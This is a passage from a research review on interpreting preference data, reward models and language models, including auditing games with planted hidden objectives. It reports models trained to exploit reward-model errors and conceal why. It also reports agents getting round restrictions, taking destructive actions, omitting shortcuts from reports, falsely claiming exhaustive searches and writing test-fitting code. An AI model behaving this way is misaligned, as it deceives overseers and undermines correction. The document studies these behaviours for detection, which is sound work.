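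Movva and colleagues stress that their features are correlations. Annotators may have disliked something else about the answers that mentioned sustainability, such as vague advice. This possibility matters a great deal for finding out what people want, but hardly matters for predicting what a reward model will learn, because training picks up a correlation whether or not it reflects anyone's reasons.

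An average can also hide disagreement among annotators. On Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points, but the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. A model trained on the average would give those people bullet points.

### Changing the labels

To test whether the descriptions were useful, the researchers took the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and reversed the recorded choices. They trained a small reward model on the altered data and tested whether it scored safe answers above unsafe ones. Its accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. Its performance on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly. The researchers did not use the reward model to train a chatbot.

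This work repaired a known problem more than it discovered a new requirement. Developers already wanted their models to refuse dangerous requests, and earlier research had found that training on LMArena's votes made models less safe, so the problem was already visible in the models' behaviour. Inspection identified which votes to change. Reversing those votes also overruled the users who cast them. The users had expressed quite clearly what they wanted, and the researchers judged that another want should take priority, which is a decision about stakeholders that an autoencoder cannot make.

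The sustainability finding is a better candidate for an unwritten requirement, which would be that a reward model should not mark down sustainability in conversations where it is relevant. Nobody appears to have stated this requirement before analysis of the data revealed it. Movva and colleagues advise developers to collect answers that guard against such associations, but they don't report that anyone has done so.

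All of this work inspects a specification rather than the model trained on it. The autoencoder uses embeddings from an unrelated model, so it can describe the choices before training starts but cannot show which of the patterns a language model will learn.

### Preferences as written principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, shows a language model one pair of answers and which one a person chose, then asks it for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the researchers keep those that most often reproduce people's choices. The result is a short "constitution" that people can read and edit.

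A language model can already predict fairly well which answers people prefer, so it could reproduce many choices without a constitution. To control for this, Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in one dataset. GPT-4o's answers matched 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one derived from 65 other reversed pairs. The constitution must therefore have contained information about the choices. But the researchers also call it a lossy summary and not the only possible one, since different lists of principles can fit the same choices.

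Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking each one's top ten features on five datasets. Of the 50 features from their method, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, against 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI, the older method. It missed the votes against refusals in LMArena and against sustainability in Community Alignment, and tended to produce general principles such as answering with clarity. Perhaps a language model that has to explain a single choice gives a respectable reason. The older method was competitive on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and each method found predictors that the other missed, so developers have reason to use both.

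Language models now often make these choices themselves. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) extends the approach to models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, looking for features on which their choices differ from people's.

### Inside the reward model

Reading preference data doesn't show what a reward model learned from it. In *Interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders* (2024), Logan Riggs examined a reward model with about 7 billion parameters that had been trained on part of HH-RLHF. Jannik Brinkmann trained sparse autoencoders on six of the model's layers, each autoencoder with 32,000 features. Riggs then looked for the features whose removal changed the model's scores most and wrote test answers to check what those features did.

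Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the reward model's score, as did conceding that the user was right and the model was wrong. Web addresses lowered the score. "I don't know" scored below an irrelevant statement about Paris, even where "I don't know" was the intended answer. This fits a later finding by Movva and colleagues that people in the same dataset tended to choose against answers that expressed uncertainty. They may have been objecting to unhelpful answers, but the reward model also gave lower scores to honest ones.

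Removing the features Riggs had found usually closed only part of the gap in scores, so other features must have contributed. One reader asked whether someone could have noticed the same things by reading high-scoring answers and editing them, as developers already do. Riggs thought that using features could work better because it isolates what differs between two answers, but didn't compare the two approaches. The objection is fair, since the faults were crude enough to show up in short test answers.

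A reward model can also be readable by design. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, compute the score as a weighted sum of features:

R = Σ wᵢzᵢ

Anyone can trace the reward model's score to the features behind it and change a feature's weight, as a doctor could edit the asthma term in the pneumonia model. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. But the reward model has tens of thousands of features, too many for anyone to read, so a language model describes them and people look at examples.

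Most other work on reward models narrows the search by starting from a known concern. *SAFER* (2025) keeps only the features that a language model rates as highly relevant to safety. *SteerRM* (2026) begins with pairs of answers that differ in format or style, then finds and suppresses the features that respond to the difference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) alters answers until the reward model changes its preference, for example by adding a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one. It then trains a classifier to recognise such cases from the features.

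In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) asked more broadly what training on preferences changes inside a language model. They left two small Gemma 2 models unchanged and trained an add-on that could only turn a model's existing sparse features up or down, so its adjustments give a readable record of what helped to satisfy the preference data. They sorted the features into three groups, covering style (such as punctuation and lists), "alignment" (such as honesty and safety), and everything else.

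The add-on relied heavily on style. In the smaller model, cancelling its adjustments to style features raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while cancelling those to alignment features raised it only to 2.63. In the larger model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style adjustments and to 2.67 without the alignment adjustments. When the researchers trained new add-ons that couldn't adjust style, both models scored higher on a test of truthfulness, though the larger one improved by less than a point.

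Ordinary training may not work the same way, because the add-on badly damaged the models' writing, and the larger model's score on a mathematics test fell from 76% to zero. The preference data also came from AI feedback, so the preference for formatting may reflect the AI judges more than people. Still, a developer who believed that the data trained models to be honest would have good reason to check.

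In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers train probes to estimate the feedback implicit in a tuned model's activations, then compare the estimates with the feedback people gave. This comparison can show that a model learned the feedback inaccurately, but not that the feedback itself left something out.

### What a developer found inside its own models

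Inspecting models in commercial use is a better test, because their developers have strong reasons to act on what they find. Anthropic publishes some of its results in system cards, the long reports that accompany its new models. These reports contain many examples of internal monitoring, but in only a few did the monitoring clearly reveal a trait that nobody had been looking for. No example documents the whole path from an unexpected trait to a new written requirement.

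In April 2026, Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it had monitored this way on a large scale during training. Staff chose most of the concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and found sparse features for them. Software sampled records of the model's work and flagged those in which a feature was unusually active. Another Claude model sorted the flagged records, and people read the most worrying groups.

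One record came from a task that required the model to delete some files. Because of a bug, the model had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it was planning this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such a workaround could teach the model to ignore implied restrictions elsewhere. This comes fairly close to a new requirement that training tasks should not reward a model for getting round a restriction that exists only by mistake. Inspection drew attention to the problem, though checking the list of tools would also have revealed the bug. Anthropic states that it sometimes fixed training problems found through monitoring, but does not say whether this was one of them.

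A second, more surprising finding concerned destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. Staff already knew from the model's behaviour that early versions sometimes took such actions. To find out why, they added vectors associated with various emotions to the model's activations. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while vectors for negative emotions such as frustration had the opposite effect. Records of the model working without added vectors showed a similar pattern. Few people would have thought to write a requirement that an assistant stay careful when calm. Destructive actions became rarer in the final version, but Anthropic doesn't attribute that to this finding.

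The same investigation gives some support to reading the data first. Staff struggled to trace changes in the model's behaviour during training to particular internal features. In some cases they had more success searching the training data for telltale phrases and commands, which led them to examples that had reinforced the unwanted behaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, describes wider monitoring. During most of the later training, Anthropic ran probes on every record for concerns chosen in advance. For the worrying cases, staff also used a tool that translates activations into short plain-language descriptions. Anthropic warns that these descriptions can contain invented details, and that they show only that the model associates a situation with a concept, not that the model is acting on that concept.

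A probe for boredom happened to flag a programming task in which the model found the finished solution in the project's history, used it, and did not mention this in its final report. Nothing in the task forbade looking there, so that part of the specification lacked the rule, although people already considered this kind of shortcut a problem. The model's written reasoning mentioned the solution, so a careful reader could have caught the shortcut without a probe.

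In another case, a user asked for an exhaustive search of a collection of papers. The model searched once, reported nothing relevant and stopped. The translated activations referred to running out of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, although the model had 2.43 million left. The instruction to search thoroughly was written down and the failure was visible in the record, so inspection provided a possible reason for the failure, not an unwritten requirement. That reason could still help developers fix the failure, since they might otherwise repeat the instruction more firmly.

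A conversation in which a writer swore at the model over mistakes in a draft is harder to interpret. The model's written reasoning called the criticisms legitimate, but the translation of its activations described the user as manipulative and abusive. If the translation was accurate, somebody would have to decide whether a model may represent a user this way as long as it stays helpful, which nobody needed a rule about before such tools existed.

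Anthropic did not use the probes' scores to train either model, which should reduce the risk, raised by Shah and colleagues, of selecting models that deceive the inspection tools. Behavioural tests have a related weakness, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. If those effects grow, the model could meet a requirement in tests but not in real use, and inspection might be one of the few ways to notice.

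The cards give selected examples, but no count of the unwanted traits that the monitoring missed. Misses can be counted in experiments where researchers planted the behaviour, but nobody has a complete list of the unwanted traits of a model in commercial use.

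## Experiments on whether people notice unexpected faults in explanations

Nobody has a complete list of a commercial model's faults, so researchers who want to count how many faults people miss have to create some. They train a model to rely on something it shouldn't, show people an explanation of the model without telling them what is wrong, and record whether anyone notices. Researchers cannot get this count from case reports, because cases in which nobody noticed a fault are rarely reported.

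### Planting an artefact

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images. The researchers wanted to find out whether explanations of the model's decisions would reveal this reliance.

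They used hand X-rays labelled by stage of development, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten breeds of dog. In each set they picked one class and added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to its training images, so that a model could recognise the class from this artefact alone. For example, the hand X-rays of children before puberty all carried the letters "MGH".

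To check that a model had learned to do so, they took images it had assigned to other classes and added the artefact. The model's score was the share of these images that it then assigned to the chosen class. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and class.

The experiments tested three kinds of explanation. The first was attribution maps, from four methods. The second was concept activation, which measures how strongly a concept such as "wrist" pushes the model towards a class, but the user has to choose the concept and supply example images. The third was a ranking of the training images by how much they influenced a given prediction.

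For the maps, the researchers scored how similar two explanations looked, with 1 meaning identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods for hand X-rays.

| What the researchers compared | Score they hoped for | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of an image with the artefact, and an ideal map that highlights only the artefact | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
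| Spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the artefact | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Spurious and normal models' maps of an image with the artefact | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row shows that someone who already suspects the model relies on the tag can use a map to confirm it. The maps were poor at showing reliance on the blur, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

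The maps also raised false alarms. For tagged dog photographs, the spurious models' maps had a similarity of 0.71 to 0.88 with the ideal map, while the maps from normal models, which ignored the tag, had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81. With the simplest method, the normal models' maps matched the ideal slightly better than the spurious models' maps. An engineer who trusted such a map could easily conclude that a normal model relied on the tag.

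The second row of the table is meant to represent an engineer who sees only images without the artefact. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this engineer to the tag, but their numbers are less clear. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which Adebayo and colleagues call weak similarity, so the maps of the two models did look different. But two normal models might differ as much, and an engineer with only one model has nothing to compare it with.

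Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms when the researchers tested for them, but it did poorly on the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models. Software that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

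The ranking of training images worked only if the user started from an image that contained the artefact. Worse, a common check on such rankings counts how many of the top images belong to the right class, and this check could make a spurious model look more trustworthy.

### Would people reject the model?

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely would not recommend using it) to 5 (definitely would). About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, about possible artefacts. The table gives the median ratings.

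| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations gave the spurious model a 3, while those who saw only its predictions gave it a 4. The explanations raised some doubt, so "ineffective" is a slightly harsh summary. But influential training images lowered the normal model's rating just as much, and no group clearly rejected the spurious model. Even with a warning, only people who saw concept activation clearly rejected it.

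These results are compatible with the successful case reports. About a fifth of the horse pictures in Lapuschkin and colleagues' study had the source tag, so someone looking at maps for ten random horse pictures would have had an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag. The tag was also visible and always in the same corner. A rare artefact, or one that changes the whole background, is much harder to find this way.

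### Information that a machine can read

A few months later, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero et al., 2022) reached a more favourable conclusion with a similar set-up. It replaced the human reader with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the model behind it is spurious. The classifier's accuracy is the explanation method's score, so a score of 50% is no better than chance.

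For each artefact (a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image), the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. With attribution maps, its accuracy was 72% to 83% on flat shapes and 99% to 100% on three-dimensional ones. Its accuracy was 68% to 89% with influential training images and 57% to 74% with extracted concepts.

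On the three-dimensional shapes, the maps revealed the fault even for images that had no artefact and belonged to other classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in those maps that a person could have used to detect it.

The two papers differ mainly in what they count as detection. Cardozo and colleagues measured whether an explanation contains any trace of the fault, whereas the 200 participants in the other paper had to notice the trace and act on it. The classifier was also trained on 70 models with the same fault, so the artefact counted as unknown only because some test images didn't contain it. An engineer with one suspect model has no such collection to learn from. Models of simple shapes can also differ harmlessly in fewer ways than models of X-rays.

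Cardozo and colleagues fairly criticise the earlier similarity scores for barely separating a good attribution map from noise. In a simple test case, an ideal map scored 1.000 for detecting a known artefact, and a map of pure noise scored 0.965. Their own measure separated the two clearly, at 82% and 51%. This weakens the conclusions drawn from the similarity scores but doesn't affect the user study.

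A better detector would only partly help with unwritten requirements. It could indicate that a model is probably relying on something unwanted, but the housing association would still need to know that this was fluent writing before deciding whether to forbid the model from using it.

### When the model is easy to read

If people overlook faults because heat maps are hard to interpret, they should do better with readable models. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Caruana, who told the story of the asthma rule, co-wrote the paper.

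The participants each examined a model that predicts from 1994 US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six used an additive model and its curves. The other five used a less readable model and SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

The researchers had built in six problems that data scientists commonly face. For instance, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which produced a spike at 38 in the chart. They asked each participant about the relationship between age and income, and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

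Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. Three noticed that two inputs contained the same information about education, three noticed that the bands for working hours were arbitrary, and one noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three names. Across these four problems, participants noticed the fault in 11 of 44 cases (25%), although the questions had pointed them to the right inputs. They did better on the other two problems, where the questions were more direct. For example, when asked directly whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, ten doubted that it would.

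Participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One of them said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The charts were probably accurate. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that SHAP is generally trustworthy when an additive model predicts a dataset as well as the less readable model does. Here the two models were 90.7% and 90.4% accurate, so the difficulty seems to have been in reading the charts.

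Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people who had experience with machine learning. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for use as the others did, and few people in either group voiced suspicion. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model's readiness above the midpoint.

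Encouragingly, people read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, and more experienced people were more reluctant to deploy the model.

The doctors in the asthma case had an easier task because they were looking at a single rule and a team was asking for their opinion of it. They also knew a lot about asthma. But nobody needs expertise to find it odd that income should jump at 38, so a lack of expertise can't fully explain the difference.

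### When seeing the model makes things worse

Seeing how a model works can even distract people from its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model calculated each price as a weighted sum of a few inputs, adding $350,000 for each bathroom, for example. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the weights.

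The researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. They were better at predicting the model's price, at least when the model used only two inputs, but this did not help them see that the price was wrong.

The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. It came back in the fourth, except among people who read a note saying the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with information and made them overlook the extra bathrooms.

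These participants were judging individual prices, not deciding whether the model's rules were acceptable, so the results apply only indirectly to requirements. Inspection did help the researchers, who had found the model's weakness by reading its weights. The weights showed that it would overprice any apartment with too many bathrooms. Reading the weights therefore worked for people looking for a way to make the model fail, but not for people who were busy judging prices.

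### Asking separately what a model should know

In the third apartment experiment, people committed to a price before the model could influence them. In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) similarly asked people for their expectations, but about the reasons for a decision. The researchers were looking for the confident errors that Lakkaraju and colleagues call unknown unknowns, in models that recognise rooms such as kitchens and bathrooms.

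They gave two tasks to separate groups of 300 online workers:

- In the "should-know" task, workers see a picture of a kitchen and a list of objects that software has detected in it. They correct the list, rate how relevant each object is, add anything missing and choose the smallest set that is enough to identify the room. They do not see what the model relied on.
- In the "really-knows" task, workers see the same picture with an attribution map. They draw boxes around the highlighted objects, name them and rate how relevant they are.

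If S is the set of concepts the model should use and R is the set it does use, the comparison gives two lists:

missing = S \ R  
spurious = R \ S

The symbol \ means "without", so the first list contains everything in S that is not in R. When a model mistook a kitchen for a conference room, R contained the chair and the ceiling, while S contained the microwave, oven, counter and sink. Someone who saw only the map might object to the chair without ever thinking of the oven.

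Comparing a model's description with a separately written list of requirements largely answers the objection that descriptions rarely draw attention to what is absent. Somebody else has already written down what should be there, so readers don't have to notice the gap themselves. Suppose the housing association asks tenants and repairs officers what should make a request urgent, and they mention gas, flooding and electrical medical equipment. If the model's description doesn't include medical equipment, the comparison will show that it's missing, even if the association has never recorded which tenants have any. The comparison would also flag fluent writing, which is in the model's description but on nobody's list.

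However, S contains only what people can put into words. Almost anyone can say what makes a room a kitchen, especially with a picture and a list of objects in front of them. But a repairs officer's sense of which leak will turn into a flood may appear on neither list. R can also be wrong, because the maps came from SmoothGrad, one of the methods that gave false alarms and missed the blur in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments.

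Sharifi Noorian and colleagues tested the method mostly on faults they had caused on purpose. For example, they left ovens out of the training images of kitchens so that the model would not learn to look for them. The software then used 300 annotated pictures per dataset to flag similar pictures that the model was likely to get wrong. They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if most of the flagged pictures are real errors and most of the real errors get flagged. Their score was on average 31% higher than that of an older method by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

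This average covers eight comparisons, and the gain was much larger for spurious concepts (about 44%) than for missing ones (about 18%). Adding the should-know task to the really-knows task improved precision and recall by only about 5%, so much of the improvement over the older method must have come from other parts of the system. The separate list makes it possible to find missing concepts, but this experiment gives only modest evidence that it finds many more errors.

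The method also found some faults that nobody had planted. One model mistook hospital rooms for bathrooms because of their sinks and counters. Everyone already wanted the model to tell these rooms apart, so this was debugging rather than the discovery of a requirement.

### How companies check models

Some companies already ask about expectations informally. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in fields such as banking, health care and transport. One data scientist in finance described asking the client, before building anything, what they thought drove the outcome. The answers could serve as a should-know list if the company kept them and compared them with the finished model.

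Hong and colleagues use the term "model breakers" for people who check a model against their own knowledge, such as doctors, business analysts, product managers and legal auditors. Many model builders wanted better ways to communicate with model breakers, and some found it hard to tell what others didn't know. One participant in health care described meetings about every three weeks where colleagues commented on the models and the team revised them.

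One interviewee found that the most important inputs were usually obvious, and that the fifth or sixth most important was more likely to reveal something new. Others were uneasy about tools such as SHAP and LIME, which explain individual predictions. One had found that LIME's explanations changed considerably with the random seed. The interviews describe how people work, but not how many faults model breakers caught or missed.

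### Whether the results still hold

These experiments tested explanation methods from 2022 or earlier, so they don't show whether people would do better with sparse-autoencoder features or plain-language descriptions of a model's activations. Later work has extended some of the methods without repeating the tests on people. *From Recognition to Understanding* (Sharifi Noorian, 2025) presents the should-know and really-knows tasks again and adds a tool for people to describe unusual images that models fail to recognise.

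The findings about people will probably stay true for longer than the findings about particular methods. Newer tools can produce thousands of features for a single model, so readers have more to overlook. A fluent description may also be easier to accept than a chart with a strange spike. The dermatologists who audited melanoma classifiers noticed unexpected cues, but they only had to describe the differences between paired pictures, not decide whether the classifier was good enough to use.

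## Audits of language models with deliberately planted behaviour

Experimenters train an unwanted behaviour into a language model, then ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. This can be more realistic than asking people to judge a fixed set of charts, because investigators can question the model, run tests on it and sometimes read its internals. The experimenters know which behaviour they planted, so they can count successes and failures. They can also compare inspection directly with behavioural testing by giving different investigators different tools.

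### A blind game with four teams

The best-known audit of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models. The model first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 things that reward models supposedly overrate, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on most of these errors and to conceal the reason. The model developed dozens of odd habits, and investigators had to find the single objective behind them. Three of the four teams succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

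Sparse autoencoders helped mainly by leading investigators to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the inspection tools previously used to win this game worked by helping investigators trace the odd habits back to the data that caused them. The autoencoder in the original game had itself been trained on the invented documents, which stated the motive. Few real investigations have documents like these. The housing association's records, for instance, contain no report explaining that staff favour fluent writers.

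Behavioural methods gave weaker clues. Investigators can ask a model to write the user's next message, or to continue a text that describes the assistant in the third person, since a model may reveal things there that it conceals in its own answers. In the original model, the first method revealed something about the reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples, and the second did so in 11.4%. By the formula that Yang and colleagues use for reading outputs, an investigator who notices every such sample must read 249 samples with the first method, or 25 with the second, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and software can easily process that many.

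Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, and both methods failed on it. They did find a sparse feature that became active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason or recommended a film, and also when it read the invented documents. But in the original Llama model, this feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual meaning would not have suggested a hidden motive. They did not run an auditing game with the new model and are unsure whether the feature would have helped anyone win.

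A person can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes language-model agents that can start afresh each time. A single agent solved Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of attempts and tended to stick to its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Inspection tools and searches of the training data were the key to solving the game. The developers had also used this game to improve the agents, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability.

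A stronger result for inspection came in May 2026. Anthropic gave agents its tool for translating activations into plain language, but no access to the data that had planted the motive. The agents identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without the tool, even when they had other inspection tools. Reading a model's internals can therefore reveal a motive that nobody had described to the investigator, although most attempts failed.

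### Comparing tools on 56 models

Results from one model with one motive may not carry over to others. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two models by training them on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and in the other two by training them on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also trained every model not to admit its behaviour, using a more effective method for half of them.

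The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model from 2025. It could always talk to the model under investigation, and 12 of the 13 tool sets gave it at least one other tool. It ended each investigation by submitting ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool set, or 11,648 investigations in total.

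Three of the tools were unusual ways of prompting the model. The investigator could have it continue raw text outside any conversation, write the user's messages, or begin its answer with words the investigator chose. Each tool had a plain version and a version in which a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

| What the investigator had besides conversation | Success rate |
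|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| User's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forced first words, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported about 37% for conversation and over 50% for the best tools. The figures in the table are from a later version, for which they corrected some of the models and reran every experiment.

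The three best tools are all behavioural, and they were no better than ordinary conversation with the model until a helper supplied the prompts. No tool set included a helper for ordinary conversation, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from trying more prompts.

Five tools read or changed the model's activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), the logit lens (which converts activations in a middle layer into likely next words), and two kinds of steering. These tools helped mainly on easier targets. Among models less well trained to conceal their behaviour, the average success rate for those trained on documents was 46.9% with these tools and 40.2% with conversation alone. For those trained on conversations, it was about 34% with or without the tools. On models that concealed their behaviour better, the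 success rate was nearly 4 percentage points lower with these tools than with conversation alone.

The best behavioural tool, which has the model continue raw text, also had favourable conditions. It succeeded in more than 80% of investigations of models trained on documents, probably because it led them to produce text like those documents. A model with a natural fault is unlikely to have been trained on thousands of reports about it. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and were better at concealment, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

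### A hidden attitude to AI regulation

One of the 14 behaviours is scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expresses when a conversation turns to specific legislation. One version of the model was trained on documents and less well trained to conceal the behaviour. An investigator found the behaviour in this version in one of 16 runs when it could only talk to the model, and in eight with the sparse autoencoder.

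The tool ran the model on 50 general prompts and listed the most active features at each word. Software removed features that concerned only grammar or punctuation, then dropped any word whose remaining features had no common theme. Among the remaining features, the investigator saw ones for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. These suggested a topic to investigate but did not show the model's attitude towards it, so the investigator asked the model about AI policy until a pattern emerged. The model was biased against regulating AI but not against regulating other things.

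Other tools did even better on the same model. Activation oracles led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and forced first words and raw text, with a helper, each led to success in 15. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case to show what sparse autoencoders can do, but on average the autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

Inspection did worse on a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the five tools that used activations helped. The investigator had the model write users' messages, and it wrote messages in which users mentioned working at Anthropic. The investigator then compared the model's replies to people from different companies. With a helper, this method succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

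In principle, inspection should be good at finding rules that no test input triggers, but activations, like outputs, depend on the input. If none of the 50 prompts involves an Anthropic researcher, the features related to such researchers may never become active.

### Why evidence did not become a conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator, by checking whether each tool's output contained useful evidence. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the investigator, for reasons that seem likely to affect human investigators too.

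Investigators often neglected useful tools or used them badly. The investigator never tried raw-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When investigators could force the first words of an answer, they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway, which revealed nothing new. The helper made a difference largely because it took over this work.

Tools also produced false leads. When steered towards honesty, models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time on those. The summaries of automated tests, most of which concerned dramatic forms of sabotage, were also distracting. Investigators who read them asked the model about a third as many questions, and half of these investigators used their questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped with some behaviours. With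 them, investigators found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for conversation alone, but they found a bias towards animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

The hardest step was forming the right hypothesis. One model, when given an impossible programming problem, writes code that works only for the test cases and presents it as a full solution. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the fault, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the model was writing answers to fit the tests. Investigators could also misread behavioural evidence. Another model becomes more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and although the summaries described this directly, investigators mistook it for a wish to please the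 user.

A more capable investigator would probably lose less of the evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of helper to matter less as agents improve. Greater capability may help less with forming the right hypothesis. Someone who already knows the answer can easily see that a feature for programming formats is relevant, but an investigator has to pick it out from many others and guess what it means.

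### A tool that makes models describe themselves

In the later paper *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 600 copies of one model different known behaviours and trained a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. When they attached it to AuditBench's models, which were not used to train it, investigators succeeded 59% of the time. Investigators succeeded 53% of the time with the next best tool and 44% with the best tool that used activations.

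These figures come from April 2026, before the corrected version of AuditBench, in which raw-text continuation reached 58.0%, so it is uncertain which tool leads now. The add-on is also hard to classify because it requires access to the model's weights, as inspection does, but investigators learn from what the model writes, as in behavioural testing.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested the add-on with the rebuilt version of Marks and colleagues' model. Across 100 questions, the model's answers described 16 of its 52 possible habits, compared with two without the add-on. None described the aim of pleasing reward models. Such a list could still help elicit requirements, since stakeholders can object to chocolate in every recipe without knowing why it is there.

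### Deciding that a trait is unwanted

AuditBench treats all 14 planted behaviours as faults from the start, but stakeholders might not agree. One model flatters users only in a "sensible and appropriate way". Another withholds information from people who might harm animals, which an animal charity could well prefer. Some owners might also accept a model's doubts about AI laws, as long as it gives reasons. The investigators didn't have to judge whether a trait was a fault, because they succeeded as soon as they described it. These experiments therefore help with only one of the three case questions, whether inspection or behaviour reveals a trait first. They don't show whether a requirement was missing, or whether anyone would adopt it.

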